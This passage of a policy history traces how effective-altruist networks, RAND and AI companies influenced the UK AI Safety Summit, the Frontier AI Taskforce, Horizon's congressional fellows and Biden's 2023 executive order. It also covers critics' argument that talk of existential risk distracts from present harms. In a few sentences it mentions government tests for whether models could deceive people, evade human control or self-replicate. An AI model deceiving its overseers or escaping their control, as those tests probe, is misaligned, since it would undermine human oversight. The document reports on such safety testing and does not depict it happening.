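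Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* calls this Sunak's first public acknowledgement of an existential danger. Six days later, the Center for AI Safety published its statement, which all three CEOs had signed.

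In June, on his first visit to the White House as prime minister, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) reports that policymakers were then "in a state of panic" about the extinction statement and had only begun to consider how to respond to ChatGPT. On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth as chair of the taskforce.

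Hogarth had co-founded the concert website Songkick and a venture capital fund, and co-wrote an annual report on the state of AI. In an April essay in the *Financial Times*, he had called on companies to slow the race to "God-like AI", so ministers knew his views when they chose him. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* says he agreed to sell his holdings in companies building large models or tools to make them safe. He would report directly to Sunak and the technology secretary. AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

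In the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), published on 7 September, Hogarth acknowledged that when he arrived, the technology department employed about 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had joined in April after interrupting his PhD. Eleven weeks after Hogarth's arrival, the team had more than 50 years of such experience combined, and by the end of October Hogarth (2023) put the figure at 150 years.

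The September report also renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, with "frontier" meaning the most capable models. The group had been set up to help Britain adopt AI, but its main job was now to test those models and judge how dangerous they were. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that when ministers made the group permanent in November, they left the work of finding public uses for AI with the department.

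### Politico's investigation

In September 2023 Politico published an investigation by Laurie Clarke titled *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. She connected Sunak's turn towards safety with effective altruism, and raised concerns about organisations including Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The Citizens, a non-profit that investigates technology and democracy, cited her article and did its own research into the taskforce's members.

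*Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (Byline Times, 2023) described the taskforce's links to effective altruism. Christiano, who sat on the advisory board, had the clearest links. He had publicly supported effective altruism, and the article noted his personal ties to Open Philanthropy at the time of its grant to OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky now advised Christiano's centre. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who helped plan the taskforce's work, had received about $2.3 million from EA bodies. The article says he received this "personally", though sums of that size usually pay for a laboratory.

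The ties are easier to see among the taskforce's partner organisations. The taskforce announced it would work with ARC Evals, Redwood Research, RAND and the Center for AI Safety. ARC Evals was part of Christiano's centre, and Open Philanthropy funded the other three, including RAND, which Jason Matheny now ran. The remaining partners were Trail of Bits, a commercial cybersecurity firm, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which would design tests for social harms. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work at Trail of Bits, later joined the AI Now Institute, one of the most persistent critics of the emphasis on existential risk.

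By contrast, three of the advisory board's seven initial members were senior security officials, including the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a fourth was a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Byline Times was as suspicious of business ties as of philosophical ones. It noted that Google had given about $10 million to Bengio's institute since 2016, and The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) described investments by Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First. These connections deserved disclosure, but a grant from Google doesn't explain why Bengio would sign a letter asking Google to stop training its best models.

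The technology department did not answer Byline Times. Hogarth's September report had said that appointments would comply with the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy, but the department would not explain what that meant in practice. Spiked (2023), a libertarian-leaning magazine, went further than either investigation, claiming that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" with the help of money from Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried.

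Officials gave MPs a fuller answer a week after the summit. Clifford said that the government regarded bias as a safety risk and rejected the division between short-term and long-term dangers, because dangerous models might arrive within a year. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant responsible for digital technology, thought that journalists had "massively oversold" the split between organisations concerned with present harms and those concerned with existential risk. At one summit session, researchers had shown that a chatbot gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed working class. But Clifford conceded that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk. Ministers later dropped some of the wider work. Fortune (2025) reports that in February 2025 the government gave the taskforce's successor a security focus and said that bias would no longer be part of its job, and that Hogarth insisted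 the focus had been on security "from the start".

### Bletchley Park

According to the Spectator's James Heale, Sunak argued in a speech on 26 October that only nation states had the power and legitimacy to keep people safe, but he did not want to "rush to regulate" a technology that nobody yet fully understood. He preferred research and agreements with other governments. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported for Bloomberg, in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, that he had also been pressing those governments to accept the phrase "catastrophic harm".

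The summit opened on 1 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing had broken codes during the Second World War. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days earlier. Delegates from 28 countries, including China and the United States, and from the European Union agreed on a declaration. It begins with the benefits of AI and with risks in areas such as housing, employment and justice, before coming to the most advanced models. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains two important phrases about these:

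- Substantial risks may come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".
- The models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

Sunak therefore got the word he had wanted, "alignment", into the declaration. The term came from the researchers who worried about superintelligence, whose vocabulary had already appeared in Britain's AI strategy of 2021. China, India and Saudi Arabia had now accepted the term too. But the declaration doesn't mention extinction or machines taking control, and Clifford told MPs that it created no formal obligations.

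He called a separate agreement on testing "a huge step forward". Nine companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk's xAI, agreed that governments could examine their next models for extreme risks before release. Clifford said this should not be left to the companies because they did not know enough about the worst biological and cyber threats to test for them, and because competition would make another six-month delay like GPT-4's very expensive. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, found the agreement light on detail. It was voluntary, and Clifford acknowledged that a company could in theory walk away the next day. Britain did not ask for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, because it wanted to test each model in the form the public would use.

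China joined the declaration but not the testing agreement, which Britain had always planned to discuss only with countries it trusted on security. The delegates also left some hard questions open, including whether companies should release powerful models for anyone to download. Supporters of release think it makes the technology more transparent and less dependent on a few American firms, while opponents point out that nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is out. Bengio agreed to chair an international report on the science before the next summit, in South Korea.

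The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Mian told MPs that it had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that funding would continue at the same level until the end of the decade. This early budget was larger than everything Open Philanthropy had given CSET. The institute is now called the AI Security Institute and gives its budget as £66 million a year.

The UK government said when it announced the institute that it would look at everything from bias to "the most unlikely but extreme risk, such as humanity losing control of AI completely". Weeks later, ministers told Parliament that misuse and loss of control were "particularly pressing". The two statements are consistent if officials judge a danger by its size as well as its probability, as effective altruists had long done in arguing for work on AI risk.

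### Why Sunak held a summit

Ministers mostly pointed to the technology as their reason for acting. Their foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) calls the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, also credits rapid advances in AI with driving the delegates to act. The timing strongly supports this. British researchers had been warning officials about superintelligence since before the Commons inquiry of 2016, but little happened until ChatGPT was released.

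New models could have worried governments for reasons other than catastrophic risk. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data because of privacy concerns, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month. The arrival of ChatGPT explains why Sunak had to do something about AI that year, but not why he held a summit on catastrophic risk.

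His search for a British role explains much of the rest. O'Malley (2023), in *What did the bletchley ai summit actually achieve?*, saw the summit as an attempt both to make Britain a major player in AI and to secure Sunak a political legacy. Britain could not outspend America or China. The G7 and the United Nations were already discussing AI in general, but no international meeting had yet made safety its main subject. Clifford admitted that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy just to get safety onto the international agenda. The government had plenty of advice on how to lead. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, also wanted the taskforce to report directly to Downing Street, and presented safety mainly as one part of a plan for national success.

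Sunak could have chosen to lead on safety without having met an effective altruist, because a summit on safety drew more prominent guests than a conference on biased hiring software would have. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, listed the American vice-president, the president of the European Commission and the best-known technology executives among those he attracted. After the summit, Sunak interviewed Musk on a stage in London.

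The companies had a more direct chance to influence Sunak. He first spoke publicly of "existential threats" in a joint statement with three of their chief executives, before Hogarth was appointed and when the taskforce had almost no researchers. The outcome also suited the companies, which accepted tests but no law and could reasonably expect lenient testing from a government that admired them. Still, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had been talking about the danger for years before they had valuable products to protect, so the meeting might have gone much the same way if they were sincere. Sunak was no keener on legislation afterwards. Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, reports that he told her that autumn that the right thing was "not to regulate", because the companies were working well with the British testers.

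The advisers' network most plausibly influenced what those testers did. The taskforce recruited its advisers and partners after the £100 million, the May meeting and the announcement of the summit, so they cannot have caused any of these, though people with similar views may have been talking to ministers earlier. The advisers and partners did help decide what the taskforce would test for, including whether a model could deceive people or operate beyond their control. In 2023 a government that wanted such tests had few other people to turn to, because Open Philanthropy had been almost the only funder paying people to learn how to do them.

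## Washington in 2023 and 2024: funded fellows and the Biden executive order

On 13 October 2023, a month after its article on Rishi Sunak's advisers, Politico published a similar investigation of Washington by Brendan Bordelon. He reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about their most powerful AI models. RAND, which had also received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, had helped draft it. Critics have cited both the fellows and the order as evidence that effective altruists were steering American policy.

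### The offices where the fellows worked

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon focused mostly on the Senate. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, was preparing AI legislation with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Those three each had a fellow from Horizon, the non-profit that had taken over Open Philanthropy's fellowship. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from a job at OpenAI. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had recently proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI.

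Bordelon asked the offices what their fellows did, and some were more forthcoming than others:

| Office | Its work on AI | What it told Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Heinrich (Democrat) | Legislation with Schumer | The fellow always worked under senior aides |
| Senator Rounds (Republican) | Legislation with Schumer | No reply |
| Senator Young (Republican) | Legislation with Schumer | The fellow worked on biosecurity, with "limited involvement" in AI |
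| Senator Blumenthal (Democrat) | Licensing proposal | Would not say whether the fellow worked on licensing |
| House Science Committee | AI research and standards | The fellow worked under the policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI rules and research | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee later hired the fellow full-time |

Bordelon's "more than a dozen" included current and former fellows outside Congress, who worked at the Pentagon, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and several think tanks.

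The fellows had access. Photographs showed at least two of them at a closed Senate meeting with technology executives in September. But Bordelon did not identify any clause a fellow had written or any senator whose mind a fellow had changed. There is some independent support for what Young's office said. Axios' *Republican AI staffers to watch* (2023) had reported in July that two permanent aides were leading Young's AI work. One of them had previously worked at Akin Gump, a law firm with a large lobbying practice.

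The best-documented attempt to change the law came from RAND. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist there whom Politico calls a well-known effective altruist, emailed several members of the Omidyar Network. The network is a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. Alstott attached a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted secrecy because the plan was not yet final.

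Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licences a few months later. The timing is consistent with Alstott having persuaded somebody on their staff, but it does not establish whose argument worked, because others had also called for licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to license AI companies, and Jason Matheny, RAND's head, had recommended licensing in the *Washington Post* and in his testimony to the House Science Committee, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023).

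After Alstott and others testified to a Senate subcommittee in September, Senator Mitt Romney said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Legislators rarely acknowledge so plainly that they have been influenced, though "underscored" suggests that Romney was already frightened.

Several new think tanks also opened in Washington that year. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) found that most had links to effective altruism. One got its money from an organisation that Open Philanthropy had paid to study AI governance. Eric Gastfriend, who had co-founded an effective altruist student group at Harvard, was financing another. Daniel Colson, who had once worked to set up such groups at every college, started a third with anonymous donations from people in technology and finance. Its staff had soon met two dozen lawmakers. By then, Colson was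 trying to distance himself from the movement. Neither man would have turned up in a search limited to Open Philanthropy's grants.

### Conflicts of interest and disclosure

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, which investigates misconduct in government, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where the organisation paying them has specific policy interests. He said they also should not draft bills or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. He described the fellowship as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress".

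That description is too strong, since Open Philanthropy was a grant-maker, not an AI company. But it had close ties to the industry. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson, said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company and called the idea that Open Philanthropy or its grantees wanted to make money "misguided".

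Licensing is a poor example of the conflict Stretton feared, at least for Anthropic. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed licences in June because the policy "looks like picking winners". If he was speaking for the company, a fellow who helped Blumenthal with his proposal was working against its stated position. The suspicion is stronger for OpenAI, because its chief executive wanted licences and a former employee worked for Blumenthal. But Open Philanthropy had no shares in OpenAI, and Bordelon had no evidence that the fellow was acting for a former employer.

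David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected that paying fellows through Horizon could disguise their connection with Open Philanthropy, effective altruism and AI companies. He asked readers to imagine that the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, the pro-Israel lobby, had set up a seemingly separate foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in Congress.

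Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told Skaggs that Horizon now operated independently but would not say how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's Levine would not give a total either, because it depended on how many fellows extended their stay. Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

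The sources of Horizon's later income are harder to trace. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show that Horizon received $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both run donor-advised funds, which pass on their clients' gifts without having to name the donors.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, worried more about what Congress would neglect. He had co-written the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022, and he told Politico that legislators seldom focus on technology for long. "There's a sense that we get one shot," he said. If Congress used it on speculative dangers, he feared, it might do nothing about biased or invasive systems already deployed. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, complained that effective altruists were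 "so homogenous in their ideology" and far better organised than the civil rights groups, which had held their own briefing on Capitol Hill in September. Those groups included Data for Black Lives, where one of the first 15 fellows had worked as an organiser, so the fellows at least were less uniform than Raji suggested.

### Why offices wanted them

Zwetsloot's main defence was that Congress needed the help. He said that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and he hoped that programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Bordelon found that critics also blamed the network's growth on Washington's shortage of technical staff. The shortage persisted into 2026, when legislators considering a draft AI law of nearly 270 pages still depended on fellows and on briefings from industry, according to Transformer's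 *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Transformer's main funder also supported Horizon, so it is not a neutral source on this subject.

Horizon said that it did not send fellows to particular offices. Its founder explained in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* that fellows received about ten weeks of mostly online training, then talked to possible hosts until both sides agreed on a match. A senator can therefore turn down a fellow, but Horizon still decides who enters the pool and what they learn about Washington before they arrive, so a programme like this could influence policy without choosing where its fellows work.

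There is a little evidence, beyond Horizon's assurances, that the fellows were free to think for themselves. The Washington Examiner found that some had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI or opposing burdensome regulation. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that the fellows held a wide range of views on effective altruism, and that some were sceptical of it.

Outside funding for congressional staff is also an old practice. The American Political Science Association's congressional fellowship has existed since 1953, according to its *Congratulations to the 2023-2024 APSA-Sponsored Congressional Fellows*. The American Nuclear Society's 2023 fellows included an engineer from the reactor company GE-Hitachi, according to *ANS names 2023 Congressional Fellows*. TechCongress has placed technologists on Capitol Hill since 2015 and planned 24 placements for 2023.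 Its *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) describes one fellow working on AI research and standards for the House Science Committee.

The closest parallel is the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which sent six AI fellows to the Senate in September 2023. Some had worked for Microsoft, Meta or Google. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists Heinrich and Rounds among their hosts, apparently in addition to the Horizon fellows already there. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that large technology companies were helping to pay for AI staff in Congress through the AAAS. These programmes compete, but they also cooperate. Horizon gave $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the AAAS, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

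The precedents show that Horizon's arrangement was normal, but Stretton's rule would also exclude an AI fellow paid by Google. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) was alarmed by Open Philanthropy's operation, but noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. For scale, that is about 24 times what Open Philanthropy had set aside for the first class of fellows. The comparison is imperfect because fellows can work inside a senator's office and lobbyists normally do not.

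### What Biden ordered

The order Biden signed on 30 October fills 36 pages of the Federal Register (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Section 4.2 is the part most relevant to effective altruism. In it Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to demand information from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or intended to. Within 90 days, the Commerce Department had to require them to report the following:

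- any current or planned training of such models, and how they protected it from attack
- who held the models' weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system do something harmful

A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose system, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of how a model might do this. It could greatly help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It could automatically find and exploit software flaws in a wide range of targets. Or it could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Bostrom had described this last danger in 2014, and the federal government now wanted companies to report on it.

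A company may not know what a model can do until after training it, so the order also set a temporary threshold that engineers could calculate in advance. The duty would apply to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second had to report that too. Such a cluster, running at its full theoretical speed, would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Commerce Department could later replace these figures.

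Biden's order did not include the licensing requirement that RAND's leaders had recommended to Congress. A company could train a model of any size as long as it told the government.

### RAND and the drafting

Matheny supplied some of the best evidence of RAND's involvement. According to the Washington Examiner, he told colleagues at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's work had contributed to new export limits and to "a key executive action" that he expected Biden to take the following week. He evidently knew when the order was coming, which supports his claim to have been close to the process, although heads of think tanks often tell their colleagues that their work matters.

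In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to Matheny demanding an explanation of RAND's role. He cited a December 2023 Politico article reporting that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4 of the executive order. According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both accounts could be true, since a think tank can send its initial recommendations as draft text.

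Cruz's letter needs to be read with caution. He presented the order as part of a campaign to censor Americans, although the reporting duty in section 4.2 is mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and the security of models. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies. He asked RAND to describe its part in detail and to name everybody who had worked on the order, so he probably did not have the drafts.

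He also claimed that the order contained all six recommendations from a RAND official's Senate testimony that September, but he did not list them. Such a match would be good evidence, though much weaker if other experts were making the same recommendations. A dated RAND draft containing the figure 10<sup>26</sup> would be stronger evidence, but neither Cruz nor the *Washington Examiner* produced one.

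The order does contain one recognisable idea from the AI safety community. Until official testing guidance was ready, companies had to report any tests of whether a model could replicate itself. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for the same ability. But OpenAI had described that test publicly, so White House staff could have learned of it without RAND.

### Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND

Open Philanthropy made at least three large gifts to RAND in 2023, all for Matheny to spend at his discretion. According to Open Philanthropy, he used the $5.5 million it gave in April to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund. A second gift was for biosecurity. Politico reported it as $10 million, given in May, but Open Philanthropy lists it as $14 million. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes the third, $10.5 million in October, the month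 of the executive order. Open Philanthropy later gave RAND at least another $13.5 million for work related to advanced AI.

The October gift came too late to have paid for much of the drafting. The earlier money might have, but RAND's spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday told Politico that it did not affect RAND's recommendations about long-term dangers, and that strict guidelines stopped any funder from influencing its analysis. Matheny and Alstott had worried about advanced AI before the gifts arrived, and both had worked in the Biden White House, so they could reach former colleagues there without a grant. The money probably gave them more staff and research, but no document shows that it secured a provision in the order.

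Muehlhauser, the donor's adviser, recommended both AI gifts. By October 2023 he sat on Anthropic's board, and Matheny, the head of RAND, had become one of five members of the trust that helps oversee the company. Both men therefore held positions at a company that the order might affect. RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's role for conflicts and that he was a "financially disinterested trustee". That addresses the concern that he would profit, but people can also become loyal to an organisation they help to run.

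### The rest of the order

The Federal Register text begins with eight principles, and extinction is not mentioned in any of them. The first covers safety and security, including biological and cyber threats and the labelling of AI-generated content. Most of the others reflect concerns that had little to do with effective altruism:

- **Workers.** They should have a say in how AI changes their jobs, including through collective bargaining, and employers should not use it for undue surveillance.
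- **Civil rights.** AI must not deepen discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing and healthcare.
- **Consumers.** Existing protections against fraud and other harms still apply when a company uses AI.
- **Privacy.** Agencies must guard against the misuse of personal data, which AI makes easier to extract and link.
- **Competition.** The government should stop dominant companies from using their chips, computing power and data to disadvantage smaller rivals.

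The remaining two principles are about the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad.

Biden's order cited the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* by name in its passage on civil rights, so the influence of Venkatasubramanian and his co-authors is easier to prove than RAND's. Venkatasubramanian had feared that attention to catastrophe would crowd out everything else, but in the order it did not. He could still point out that the Blueprint's principles are general, whereas section 4.2 of the order gave companies a specific duty with a deadline.

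President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in a June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's. Officials may have borrowed from the earlier text, but it seems that even a government that disliked RAND's network could find parts of Biden's order useful.

### A warning from the House Science Committee

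The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the federal government, was to house a new AI Safety Institute and pay for outside research. On 14 December 2023 six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director to ask how the institute would award and oversee its grants, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023).

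The letter was unusually critical of AI safety as a field. The members complained that the field's findings were "often self-referential" and had not been improved by expert criticism (quoted in Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). Researchers also disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. The members warned that good tests could take years to develop, and asked NIST to hold safety researchers to the same scientific standards as anyone else who received federal money. Navaie's later check of alignment papers partly supports their complaint.

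They did not name the organisations they had in mind. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported, citing two unnamed people, that RAND was one of the planned recipients. A footnote in the letter cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as a worrying example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. A later copy of the article adds that a RAND spokeswoman said the committee had misrepresented the think tank.

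The letter is evidence against the view that the network had taken over Washington. The House Science Committee had a Horizon fellow on its staff that autumn, and Matheny had testified to it in June. Yet the committee's Republican and Democratic leaders questioned the quality of the research that people like him were promoting.

### Horizon after Biden

Horizon kept growing after Politico's articles and after Biden left office. By late 2025, according to the Washington Examiner, it had placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic offices in Congress, and at the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the White House. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. Many fellows received permanent jobs afterwards. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship by the time of its assessment stayed in policy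 or public service. Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors, but the programme's purpose was to keep people in government.

The newspaper looked for an effect on export controls, which many effective altruists support. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow had supported such controls while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of the most advanced chips. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office and Elizabeth Warren's had also written letters together about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China.

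Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the act. Horizon said that it takes no policy positions and that host organisations direct the fellows' work. Security hawks also favour export controls, so a Republican senator could easily have introduced the same bill without a fellow. The profiles are better evidence because they show that Horizon's fellows worked on export controls and that Horizon advertised this work.

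Horizon was still recruiting in July 2026. Binghamton University's advertisement *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026) invites applications from people with expertise in emerging technology. It says that past fellows have included historians, lawyers and doctors, and that some were placed in the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself.

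## Critics who see distraction, commercial interest or ideology

Many researchers who studied the harms of existing AI systems thought governments had begun to worry about the wrong danger. Suresh Venkatasubramanian feared that Congress would waste its one chance to legislate, and others had made similar complaints since the pause letter of March 2023. Some argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from people AI was already hurting. Some thought AI companies encouraged the fear because it was good for business. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the fear to a group of utopian ideologies with roots in eugenics.

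### The distraction argument

The pause letter had cited a paper on language models by Gebru and her co-authors, who replied within days in a statement for DAIR (2023), the research institute she founded. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but objected that it did nothing about the exploitation of workers, the theft of data or the concentration of power in a few companies. They blamed longtermism, which they called a "dangerous ideology", for directing attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds". They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do, and they wanted gig workers, artists and immigrants under automated surveillance to have a say in the rules.

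*Nature* took a similar position in an editorial that June, urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Huw Price, who had co-founded the Cambridge centre with Jaan Tallinn, asked in reply why people could not care about both kinds of risk.

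Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in the magazine *Noema* that a dramatic subject can crowd out a duller one. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers and donors have to choose among subjects, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. A rule designed for one danger may also make another worse. For example, restricting the release of open models might help to stop an uncontrollable AI from spreading, but it would make models harder for outsiders to inspect and could protect monopolies. They still wanted some research on extinction from AI, but denied that the risk belonged beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

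Officials' limited attention does not prove that concern about superintelligence displaces concern about current problems, though. The time they spend on superintelligence might otherwise have gone to subjects unrelated to AI, and someone who starts worrying about superintelligence may also become more interested in biased hiring software. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on current problems could also help prevent extinction. Whether displacement occurs needs investigation, but for two years people on both sides mostly asserted their answer.

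### What headlines do to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on members of the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, while those in the second were half American and half British. They read five headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

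The participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter. The existential headlines raised their rating of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their rating of its capacity for immediate harm did not fall, and in the first study it rose by 0.18. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

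One result in the second study went the other way. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even with no real effects. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The third study was larger and found no such drop, so chance is a reasonable explanation.

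These experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, that people who read about doomsday stop caring about discrimination. But the participants were paid volunteers who read a few headlines once, whereas the critics were worried about months of news coverage. The published results are also mainly separate ratings, so participants could rate both dangers highly without trading one off against the other, as legislators must when they divide their time.

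In a summary for the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. An essay on LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, took the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but a survey of the public cannot establish that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, is more careful, noting that the study leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

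### What happened to laws and funding

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at institutions instead. They are mostly philosophers, and they reconstructed the argument from newspaper articles and blogs. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
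3. It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future.
4. It leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future systems.

A further premise is that these effects distract people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any of this. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT had probably caused both the investment and the fear. Executives in other industries have long dominated policy debates without predicting the end of the world. Politicians had also kept working on current problems. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. The same year, he vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophes from the largest models, partly because he thought it overlooked the dangers of smaller ones.

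One of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The team's evidence consists of examples, and someone with the opposite view could also have found examples to support it. They concede that some trade-offs exist. Cleaning training data of bias may be a high priority for someone worried about discrimination but useless against a machine seeking power.

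Counts of legislation are less easy to select. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) sorted the AI bills that it followed in American state legislatures that year by subject. The largest categories and the two most likely to include existential risk were:

| Subject | Share of bills |
|---|---|
| Government use of AI | 14.6% |
| High-risk AI and automated decisions | 11.7% |
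| Generative AI | 10.9% |
| Employment | 9.6% |
| Health | 8.8% |
| AI safety | 5.4% |
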